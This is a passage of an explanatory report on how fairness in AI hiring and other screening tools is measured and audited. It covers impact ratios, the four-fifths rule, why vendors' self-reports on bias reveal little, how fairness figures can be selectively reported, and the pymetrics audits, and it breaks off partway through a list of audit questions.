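# Company self-reports and outside audits of AI fairness: what they can and cannot show

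## How unfair outcomes are measured and who can check them

An AI fairness audit checks whether software that screens, scores or ranks people treats one group worse than another. Employers use such software to sift job applications, and banks use it to decide on loans. The companies that build and use it publish claims about its fairness, and some let outsiders examine it. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, where the software is now common. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms.

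A woman applies for an office job. The employer has her play a dozen short games on a website, software scores her play, and a week later she learns she will not get an interview. She wonders whether the software treats women worse than men. Could she find out herself, or could the employer, the company that built the software, an auditor one of them hires, a university researcher or a government agency?

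The applicant is in the worst position to check whether the tool is fair. She knows only her own result, and a single rejection could come from a tool that favours women or one that holds them back. To tell which, she would need everyone's results, sorted by sex. She may not get a second try, either. The company pymetrics, whose games worked much like the ones above, stored each applicant's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days.

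Pymetrics was the vendor, which built and sold the tool, and the employer was the deployer, which used it on applicants. According to Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained pymetrics's records for 2018 to 2022, the employer picked at least 50 of its current staff in the role. The vendor trained a model to distinguish their gameplay from that of random people in its database, scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and marked everyone below 0.5 as "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications received that mark. With about 2,400 applications per position, a hiring manager was unlikely to look again at the ones marked this way.

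The employer holds the results of its own applicants, and the vendor holds those of every client's applicants (156 employers, in these records). These results may not show fully how women fared, because the records lacked a gender for 52% of applicants. They also lacked a race for 60%. Applicants choose whether to give this information, and each employer decides whether the vendor may ask for it. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the company who examines the system, starts with less data than the employer or the vendor and depends on what others provide or what outside testing can reveal.

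### Intent and effect

An employer who marks women down because they are women discriminates on purpose, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. But a rule that never mentions sex can still turn away far more women than men. When a neutral rule leads to a markedly lower selection rate for one group, this is called adverse impact, or disparate impact. *Select Issues* (2023), guidance on hiring software from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, gives the example of a physical agility test.

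Adverse impact is the more likely problem with software. A model can disadvantage a group without being given an applicant's sex, race or other protected characteristic (a trait on which the law forbids discrimination), because it can rely on another variable that correlates with the trait.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to disparate-impact liability, traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without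 it. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

A disparity in outcomes is not enough to make an employer liable. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes it, and the employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the employer equally well with a smaller disparity, but that the employer refuses to adopt. This last argument is easier to make about software than about a paper test. The EEOC noted in 2023 that developing an algorithm can produce several versions of comparable quality, so an employer that considered a less discriminatory version and rejected it may be liable. An employer that bought its tool can still be liable even if the vendor gave it wrong assurances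 about the tool.

### Rates, ratios and gaps

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women applied for the job, and that the tool advanced 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, use these numbers to explain the standard measures. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool passes or recommends: 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so for women it is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Subtract instead of dividing and the result is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two selection rates, here 10 percentage points. (Demographic parity is the state in which every group passes at the same rate.)

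The gap between two groups' pass rates and the impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, can give different impressions of the same results. If a tool passes 90% of men and 80% of women, the gap is 10 points and the impact ratio is 0.89. If it passes 20% of men and 10% of women, the gap is still 10 points but the ratio drops to 0.5. For a very selective job, with rates of 2% and 1%, the ratio is also 0.5 but the gap is only 1 point. A company that reports only one of these figures can choose the one that makes its tool look fairer.

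Hiring audits mostly use the ratio because of the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that the EEOC (1978) adopted with three other federal bodies. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths that way. In the example, the women's rate is exactly four-fifths of the highest rate, a case the guidelines don't address. In practice, people treat a ratio of 0.8 as a pass. If the tool had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

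That a single applicant can decide the matter is a fair warning about how much weight the rule will bear. The EEOC's own description in 2023 was "merely a rule of thumb". It is not the legal test, and courts often prefer to ask whether the difference is statistically significant, that is, too large to put down to chance. Bommasani and colleagues require both: an impact ratio below 0.8, and a value of at least 1.96 for

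$$z = \frac{s_m - s_w}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_m}+\frac{1}{n_w}\right)}}$$

where (in the example) $s_m$ and $s_w$ are the selection rates of men and women, $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of everyone together. If the tool really passed both groups at the same rate, chance would produce a difference that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty.

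For 100 men and 100 women the formula yields 1.42, so the difference could well be luck. At the same rates, it yields 2.01 with 200 of each and about 4.5 with 1,000 of each, while the impact ratio stays at 0.8. The two tests can also contradict each other. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule, but z is only 0.9 and the difference is just two people. If a large employer screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and passes 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, which passes the rule, but z is about 7 and 500 women have missed out who would have advanced at the men's rate. This second case is the more worrying one for software that screens thousands of applicants. Under the guidelines, a small difference may still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a large one may not if the numbers are tiny.

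A good ratio also doesn't protect an employer that discouraged women from applying. An employer with a bad ratio may be excused if it recruited unusually widely among women. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" provision, the agencies will usually leave the individual parts of a hiring process alone if the whole process shows no adverse impact. A screening tool that rejects too many women could therefore escape attention if later interviewers favoured women.

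Other measures of fairness count mistakes. Under the standard of equal error rates, a tool is fair if it wrongly rejects capable men and capable women equally often, and wrongly passes incapable men and incapable women equally often. If the 50 men and 40 women the tool passed in the earlier example were exactly the applicants who could do the job, the tool made no mistakes, so its error rates are equal even though its selection rates are not. If instead 50 men and 50 women could do the job, the tool might pass all 50 capable men, 25 capable women and 25 women who could not do the job. The impact ratio would be 1, but the tool would have wrongly rejected half of the capable women and none of the capable men.

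Computing error rates requires knowing which applicants could have done the job, and an employer rarely learns this about the people it rejected. This is probably one reason why selection rates are the main measure used in hiring. Another drawback of selection rates is that they don't show whether the tool identifies good candidates. Software that chose applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, given enough applicants.

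The 1978 guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional because they can make an employer liable for effects alone, regardless of its likely intent. The Office reasoned that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a motive to choose people by race to avoid a disparity. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. In the Office's reading, a disparity matters only as evidence of hidden intent. The Supreme Court in Griggs had read the same statute as aimed at the consequences of hiring practices, not just the motives behind them.

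Such an opinion lacks the weight of a court ruling, as CBS News reported, though it will probably make complaints to the EEOC harder to win. The agency had already stopped enforcing the doctrine after a 2025 executive order, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Private plaintiffs can still sue over adverse impact, an employment lawyer pointed out in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The EEOC has since put the repeal of the guidelines on its agenda. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes this as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is going to the White House for review.

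### Kinds of check and levels of access

The cheapest kind of check is self-disclosure, in which a company publishes figures it produced itself. For example, researchers at pymetrics compared selection rates across many demographic groups and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Any other check is a third-party audit, an examination by someone outside the company, with or without its cooperation. The company may commission the audit itself. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and supported its claim that it constrained its models during training to avoid adverse impact. The law may also require an audit, as New York City's Local Law 144 has done since July 2023 for automated hiring tools.

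Anyone can send an employer applications from invented people and compare the replies, without needing permission. In the largest study of this type, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. Such a test can reveal unfair outcomes, but the researcher cannot see whether software or a person made the decision. It would also be awkward to run on our applicant's employer, because someone would have to play the games for each invented applicant.

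The study by Bommasani and colleagues is harder to classify as a self-report or an outside audit. The vendor supplied data on about 4.2 million applications under an agreement that gave it no power to edit, restrict or veto the research, but the researchers had to accept confidentiality terms and an end date for their access.

The rejected woman's remaining option is an official investigation. She can file a charge of discrimination, a signed statement asking the EEOC to act, without having everyone's results. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect each sex and racial group, and have them available for inspection. If an employer has kept none and the group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

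What these people can establish depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes for a given input). Outside-the-box access covers resources beyond the model itself, such as training data, documentation, logs and the staff who built it.

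In our applicant's case, an auditor with black-box access could run the recorded play of 100 men and 100 women through the model and count how many of each pass. White-box access would let the auditor look for the features of play that lower the women's scores. The auditor would need the training data to find out whether the 50 employees whom the employer chose as examples were nearly all men, and the logs to calculate the selection rates of real applicants. Both are outside-the-box material. Someone who tests without permission has black-box access at best. How much access is enough is disputed, but Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditor had.

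## Why company reports on discrimination say little

The vendor of a screening tool has every client's results, so it could publish the selection rates for men and women at any time. According to an old argument in economics, it should want to publish them.

### Why silence should not pay

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. He may leave the label blank, but he may not lie. If he leaves it blank, a buyer who thinks about it will conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, the buyer will take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller can work this out too, so he writes the true number.

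Vendors of hiring tools ought to behave the same way. A vendor whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.95 publishes it, so that employers don't take the tool for an average one. The tools without a published figure are now worse on average, which gives the vendor at 0.9 a reason to publish, then the vendor at 0.85, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981) found the same in *Good News and Bad News*, using a model of a salesman whose buyers expect that anything he withholds is bad for his product. If this is right, a law that forces companies to publish adds little to a law against lying.

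Grossman specified that his argument holds only if making the statement costs almost nothing, the buyer can check it, and the buyer knows that the seller knows the truth. He contrasted a diamond's weight, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is not. The claim "Our AI is unbiased" is more like the doctor's boast than the diamond's weight.

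Buyers also often can't tell whether a vendor has measured fairness at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In his model, some managers have no information, and those with bad news can pass for them by staying silent. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) makes the more general point that unravelling fails when a seller may have no evidence and cannot prove that she has none. This applies to AI vendors, who can publish an impact ratio but can hardly prove that they never computed one.

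A worked example gives an idea of how much a vendor can hide this way. Suppose that 1,000 vendors sell tools whose impact ratios spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and that half of the vendors have measured theirs. A vendor that knows its ratio can publish it truthfully or say nothing. Employers pay more for a higher ratio, and they assume that a silent vendor's tool has the average ratio of all silent vendors' tools. There will be some cut-off $t$ above which a vendor that knows its ratio publishes and below which it keeps quiet. The silent group then consists of the 500 vendors that never measured, with an average of 0.75, and the $500(2t-1)$ that measured and came out below $t$, with an average of $(t+0.5)/2$. A vendor exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so $t$ must equal the average of the silent group:

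$$t = \frac{500 \times 0.75 + 500(2t-1)\times\frac{t+0.5}{2}}{500 + 500(2t-1)} = \frac{t^2 + 0.5}{2t}$$

This gives $t^2 = 0.5$, so the cut-off is about 0.71. Of the 500 vendors that know their ratio, 293 publish it. Employers can't distinguish the other 207 from the vendors that don't know theirs. The tools from those 207 vendors have an average ratio of 0.60, but employers treat each one, even a tool at 0.5, as if its ratio were 0.71. The published ratios average 0.85, so anyone who judged the market by them would think it much fairer than it is.

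The more vendors have measured, the harder it is for one with a bad result to stay silent and pass as one that hasn't measured. If nine in ten had measured, the cut-off for publishing would drop to 0.62, and if all of them had, everyone would publish, as in Grossman's model. In the example, every vendor also has a reason to measure, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. On average, employers will credit a vendor that measures with a ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for one that doesn't. If vendors still prefer not to measure, the reason must lie outside the model.

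Real buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple version of the disclosure game. Senders published good news and withheld bad news, as expected, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. An employer that buys a screening tool every few years, and perhaps never learns the tool's true impact ratio, gets hardly any feedback. If employers in the example assumed every silent vendor was average, the cut-off would rise to 0.75, and they would overrate the silent tools, whose true average would still be about 0.71.

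### The legal risk of looking

Most obviously, the example leaves out the law. In a US lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and these are likely to include an internal bias test. A rejected applicant can use the test to show the disparity she has to prove. If the company compared several versions of its model and did not pick the fairest, she may also be able to cite a fairer version as a less discriminatory alternative.

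A bad result can cost an employer money before anyone sues. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* that the 1978 federal guidelines require an employer to validate a selection procedure only if it has an adverse impact. Validating a procedure means producing evidence that it helps predict job performance. An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.75 may therefore have to pay for a validation study that it could have skipped if it had not looked or had found 0.85.

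Legal risk deters vendors from publishing, and economists have long known that such a deterrent stops unravelling part of the way down. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces that result to work from the early 1980s. Suppose that publishing a figure harms a vendor in the example as much as losing 0.1 from its ratio. The cut-off rises from 0.71 to 0.81, and the number of vendors that publish falls from 293 to 186. Every published ratio now passes the four-fifths rule, even though 60% of all the tools fail it.

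A company that doesn't check for discrimination takes a legal risk in principle, because federal agencies may hold missing records against an employer. But the EEOC no longer enforces the disparate-impact doctrine, so the remaining risk comes mostly from private lawsuits, in which the plaintiff's lawyers look for the records that such checks create. The change in federal policy has probably made not checking more attractive.

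Many companies also have an innocent reason for not knowing whether their tools discriminate, because they don't know their applicants' race. At the rates in the pymetrics records, the vendor would know the race of about 960 of a position's 2,400 applicants. A group that made up 5% of those 960 would have only 48 people, so chance could change its impact ratio substantially. The people who choose to answer may also differ from those who don't. A vendor in this position could honestly say that it has no reliable figure, but a vendor with a reliable, unfavorable figure could make the same claim.

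Still, a company can have good reasons to test for discrimination. Employers want tools that won't get them sued, and vendors want to sell them such tools. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that vendors aim to satisfy the four-fifths rule, even though the law allows disparities an employer can justify, because passing may prevent a lawsuit. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, note that many attempts to make models fair refer to the rule as a measure of compliance with discrimination law. Vendors can therefore use a claim to satisfy the rule as a selling point.

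Testing could also become a better defence. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that a company defending a model with discriminatory effects should have to show that it searched reasonably for a fairer one before using the model. If courts agreed, a company without test records would struggle to defend its model. Sceptics reply that such a search might never end, since one more attempt could always turn up a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a statistical procedure meant to let a company show that it has searched enough.

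These are decent reasons to test and to advertise a good result, but they give a company little reason to publish a bad one. A company would use the records of a search in court, possibly years later, and publishing an impact ratio of 0.74 would not help a vendor's sales.

### Choosing the measure, the data and the date

A company that publishes a fairness figure has usually had some choice about which one. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to abuse that choice. Without reporting any incorrect number, a company can try many fairness measures and report only those that come out well, or it can keep one measure and change which attributes it analyzes.

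The paper's best-known example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants, who were more often labelled high-risk and then did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed the program, replied with a different measure: a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. *Fairness Hacking* calls this arguably the most famous case of the practice. That seems a little harsh on Northpointe, because ProPublica had also chosen a measure, and an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both when two groups reoffend at different rates. Still, the case illustrates how a company and its critics can disagree about whether a product is fair and both be right by the measures they chose.

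A company can change its fairness score without changing the measure. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) trained 61,440 versions of a model that predicts from US census data whether someone on a low income has public health insurance. They scored the same predictions from each version in 28 ways. They varied whether they compared white people with everyone else combined or kept each racial group separate, whether they left out certain racial groups, and whether they tested on everybody or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens. The score was always the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the rate of true positives and one in the rate of false positives, so 0 means equal treatment and 1 means the greatest possible inequality.

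For 94.5% of the models, the score moved by at least 0.9 depending on how the researchers ran the test. For one model with a typical amount of variation, the score never rose above 0.48 when everyone who wasn't white was put in a single group. When the groups were kept separate, it never fell below 0.33 and sometimes reached 1. Some of this is probably noise. A few of the census categories are small, and in a subset such as one city, a group of a handful of people can easily have an error rate of 0% or 100%. In a research paper, that would be a reason to distrust the extreme scores, but a company that picks its own figure can report one that looks good by chance.

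A company can report a flattering result without meaning to. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, each with software meant to shrink the gap between men's and women's approval rates. Developers normally train a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. The researchers divided the data at random ten times and measured the gap in the test part each time. They then picked the division on which the worst model looked best.

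| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression is about twice as unfair as the other three models on average, but it is the fairest of the four on the chosen division of the data. A developer who divided the data only once, and happened to get that division, would in good faith pick the model that is least fair on average. Logistic regression was also the least fair on average in a set of German credit data, where the chosen division reduced its gap from 9.2 points to 0.8. The paper's name alludes to p-hacking, the practice of re-running an analysis until something turns out statistically significant.

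Black and colleagues also trained and tested the models on people in one area of Boston, then applied them to people in another. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 points to 30.6, and the gap for the random forest rose from 1.0 to 5.9. All four models got worse, as did all four in a second experiment with census data on income. A vendor's figure from its own test data may therefore be a poor guide for an employer in another city, whose applicants are different. The researchers suggest, among other remedies, that developers announce their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run, which would make a lucky pick easier to spot.

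A company can also choose to publish the quarter with the best results. The tool in the earlier example passes 50% of men and 40% of women, so its true impact ratio is 0.8. If a company screens 100 men and 100 women each quarter, the ratio for any one quarter will be 0.9 or better about 23% of the time by chance alone. Over a year, the chance of at least one such quarter is nearly two in three.

A company can also leave an old figure on its website. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models sellers who differ only in how old their information is. It finds that when certifying the date costs something, sellers with fresh information certify the date and those with stale information stay silent. The model isn't about fairness, but it gives readers reason to assume that an undated fairness figure is old.

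### What companies have published

Raghavan and colleagues made an early attempt to find out what vendors tell the public. In April 2019 they started with 322 recruitment companies and kept the 18 that had an English-language website and sold assessments of applicants using some kind of predictive technology. They followed every link on each site, downloaded the reports and watched the webinars. They did not ask for product demonstrations, so vendors may have told prospective clients more.

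Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, though some mentioned only the bias of human recruiters. Only seven mentioned legal compliance or adverse impact in their own assessments, and three of those (HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics) named the four-fifths rule. Thirteen did not say whether they had validated their assessments. PredictiveHire stated on its site that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." Knockri said on its site that its AI was unbiased because of its "full spectrum database". Good&Co was probably the most forthcoming vendor. It published validation studies of its personality test and a detailed audit of how scores differed between groups, but did not publish either for the algorithm that used those scores to recommend people for "culture fit".

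That was over seven years ago, and some of these vendors have since had to publish audits in New York. But the pattern fits the theory fairly well. Nearly all the vendors talked about bias, which took little effort, and only a few gave figures that a buyer could check.

More recent surveys cover developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, including hiring tools. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It grades how much each source reported on seven subjects, including bias, unequal performance across groups, privacy and environmental impact. A source got 0 for a subject it didn't mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of how it was obtained, and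 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

The gap is large, but part of it probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside papers that evaluate models on these subjects, so each paper naturally covers at least one of them, while a developer's report gets a 0 for each subject it skips. The grades measure detail, not quality, so a detailed description of a poor test would score 3. Some of the researchers had worked on models in the sample, which they disclosed.

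The search problem does not affect the comparison between developers. On bias, Google averaged 2.0, Meta 1.5, OpenAI 1.47, Anthropic 1.22, Mistral 0.27 and Stability AI 0. On unequal performance across groups, which is closer to what an employer would want to know, Google scored 1.33, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67.

Company reports on bias have also become less detailed. Weighted by number of models, the study's quarterly scores average about 0.9 for 2022 and 2023 and about 0.6 for 2024 and the first three quarters of 2025. The mix of developers changed over those years, which could explain some of the drop, but individual companies also reported in less detail. Meta reported in detail on bias in its early Llama models and only vaguely in its most recent release. The score for the third quarter of 2025 was higher, at 1.09, but it covers just 11 models.

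The researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One, at a for-profit developer, said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Another interviewee said that companies worry about toxic output because they count it as a corporate risk, and that bias and unequal performance affect their reputation less. This is a problem for the unravelling argument, which assumes that buyers punish companies that don't disclose. Ten interviews can't establish how common these views are.

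*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their models, from training data to usage policies. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added new companies. Still, most companies scored in both years went down, by amounts ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral.

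The index, which covers far more than fairness, found that companies publish many evaluations of their models, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the answers to a test will do well on it, and that includes bias tests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all sat in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a high one. In Grossman's market, by contrast, the best companies would compete to set themselves apart.

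### What a system card covers

Developers report on bias mainly in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. One 2026 card from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a section of about six pages on "bias and integrity", with roughly two pages each on political even-handedness, a benchmark called BBQ and election integrity. In the card for two other 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic summarised the results in this area as similar to those of its earlier models.

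BBQ stands for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A typical question describes two people and leaves out the information needed to choose between them. For instance: an older man and a younger man both asked for help at a computer shop; which of them was bad with technology? The correct answer is that one can't tell. (Other questions do supply the information, to check that the model will use it even when it contradicts a stereotype.) Accuracy alone would not reveal whether the wrong answers lean in one direction, as *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so the benchmark has a bias score as well. For questions without enough information it is

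$$s = (1-a)\left(\frac{2\,n_b}{n} - 1\right)$$

where $a$ is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, $n$ is the number on which it picks one of the two people, and $n_b$ is the number of those picks that match the stereotype. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and 8 of its 10 wrong answers match the stereotype. The part in brackets is 0.6, which is a strong lean, but the final score is only 0.06, because the model seldom commits itself.

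A model that always answers "can't tell" gets a perfect 0 on such questions, and good models now come close. In *HALF* (2025), Claude 4 scored 0.0 on race, gender identity and sexual orientation. Its worst category was age, at 9.4 points from zero on a scale of 100. Across all categories, it averaged 3.3 points from zero, compared with 9.5 for GPT-4.1 and 16.7 for a small Llama model.

These are real improvements, because a model should not guess that the older man is bad with computers. But a language model that ranks 500 applications for an employer does not have the option of answering "can't tell", because it has to put someone first. BBQ also names the group in the question, which is a clear cue that the question is about stereotypes, whereas the only hints in an application may be a first name and the name of a college. And a BBQ score is not a selection rate, so it can't be used to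 calculate an impact ratio. A model could get a perfect score on BBQ and still rank women's applications below men's.

The rest of the section in the system card uses "bias" in another, political sense. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias". The company wants its models to treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality of analysis, and it tested six models with an automated measure it devised. Fortune (2025) reported the announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Even-handedness is a sensible goal for a chatbot that millions of people consult, and publishing a method is more useful than only claiming to be even-handed. But a company can report at some length on bias without addressing whether its model treats Black and white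 applicants alike.

### A false claim and its price

In Grossman's model, sellers cannot lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* makes explicit that this requires fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. The case of IntelliVision, a San Jose company that sold face recognition software, gives some idea of how strong those laws are for claims about fairness.

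A home security system and a smart home touch panel used IntelliVision's software to let people gain access by scanning their faces. From late 2018 to early 2024, the company made claims on its website such as "zero gender or racial bias", which it attributed to training on millions of faces from around the world. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of deceiving customers. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had no tests to support the claim, and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to create variants of those images.

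Outside tests contradicted IntelliVision's claim. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, runs a public testing programme for face recognition. It has found that many algorithms match the wrong person more often for African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones, and more often for women than for men. IntelliVision submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the results on NIST's website indicated that their error rates differed by sex and by region of birth. Customers could have looked up these results, yet the claim stayed on the company's site until early 2024. Hiring tools have had no comparable public test, so a false claim about one could presumably last longer.

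The company settled, and the order forbids it to misrepresent how its software performs across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or to make any claim about lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. The FTC noted that each violation of a final order can cost up to $51,744. The order became final in mid-January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025).

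All five commissioners voted for the complaint and settlement, but one wrote separately about the meaning of "bias". Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, did not want the agency to rule that unbiased software must have equal error rates for every group. He thought that definition was open to philosophical and political dispute, and mentioned other definitions, such as whether the developers intended to discriminate or how hard they tried to avoid disparities. He objected that IntelliVision had used the word without defining it. A company that does so must be able to support every reasonable meaning a customer might give the word, including equal error rates.

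On that reasoning, a vendor takes a considerable risk by advertising "zero bias" and much less by accurately advertising an impact ratio above 0.8 on its own test data, even though it chose both the measure and the data. The case also gives a vendor that has measured a disparity but published nothing no reason to publish it, because the FTC charged IntelliVision over what it had said.

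## How company-wide averages hide disparities in single jobs

A vendor that screens people for hundreds of jobs may advertise a single impact ratio for all of them together. Even if that ratio is accurate, recent and well above 0.8, an applicant may learn nothing from it about her chances at the one job she applied for.

### Two jobs that cancel out

Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 100 White and 100 Black people apply for each.

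| Job | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 (White applicants) |
| Finance | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 (Black applicants) |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The vendor can truthfully report a perfect ratio even though each job fails the four-fifths rule. Favoring Black applicants for warehouse jobs does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

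Could the finance result be luck? Of the 200 people who applied for the finance job, 60% passed, so the earlier formula for z, known as the two-proportion z-test, gives

$$z = \frac{0.7-0.5}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 \times \left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 2.9$$

If the tool passed both groups at the same rate, a difference this large would occur about once in 250 tries. For the two jobs combined, the difference and z are both zero.

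Pooling can hide a disparity even when it runs in the same direction in every job. Suppose the tool passes 80% of White and 60% of Black applicants for the warehouse job, and 40% and 30% for the finance job. In both jobs, the Black pass rate is 0.75 times the White rate, which fails the four-fifths rule. If 300 of 400 Black applicants apply for the warehouse job, 300 of 400 White applicants apply for the finance job, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled pass rates are 52.5% for Black applicants and 50% for White applicants. The tool then appears to favour Black applicants slightly.

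Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it can also make a vendor look less fair than it is. If both groups pass at the same rate within each job, but Black applicants mostly apply for the more selective one, the pooled ratio will show a disparity that exists in neither job. A vendor with a poor pooled ratio may therefore be right to object that it is misleading.

### Two clean results for pymetrics

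Three teams have examined the game-based tool from pymetrics, all with the company's cooperation, and the first two found no problem.

The first team worked for pymetrics. It studied 60 models that the company had built for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020, and that had screened about 400,000 people. Fifty-two of the models had screened enough Black applicants to compare them with White applicants. The average impact ratio for that comparison was 0.93, weighted toward jobs with more minority applicants. For women compared with men, the average was 0.98.

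The team also published a standard deviation of 0.10 for the Black–White ratio, which measures how much the ratios for individual jobs varied around the average. If the spread was roughly bell-shaped, about one job in ten had a ratio below 0.8. Some of those low ratios would have been due to chance, and the weighting makes the estimate rough. Still, a careful reader could have guessed from the company's own figures that some jobs had a problem.

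The second team came from Northeastern University. In 2020 pymetrics funded an outside audit through a grant to the university, and had to pay the grant before seeing the findings. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

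The auditors had far better access than most outsiders get. They read the source code and internal manuals, watched an employee train and release a model, and received the working files of seven completed client projects, one of them with its data. They set out to answer five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Did the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the tests by supplying doctored data?
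- Could a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model?
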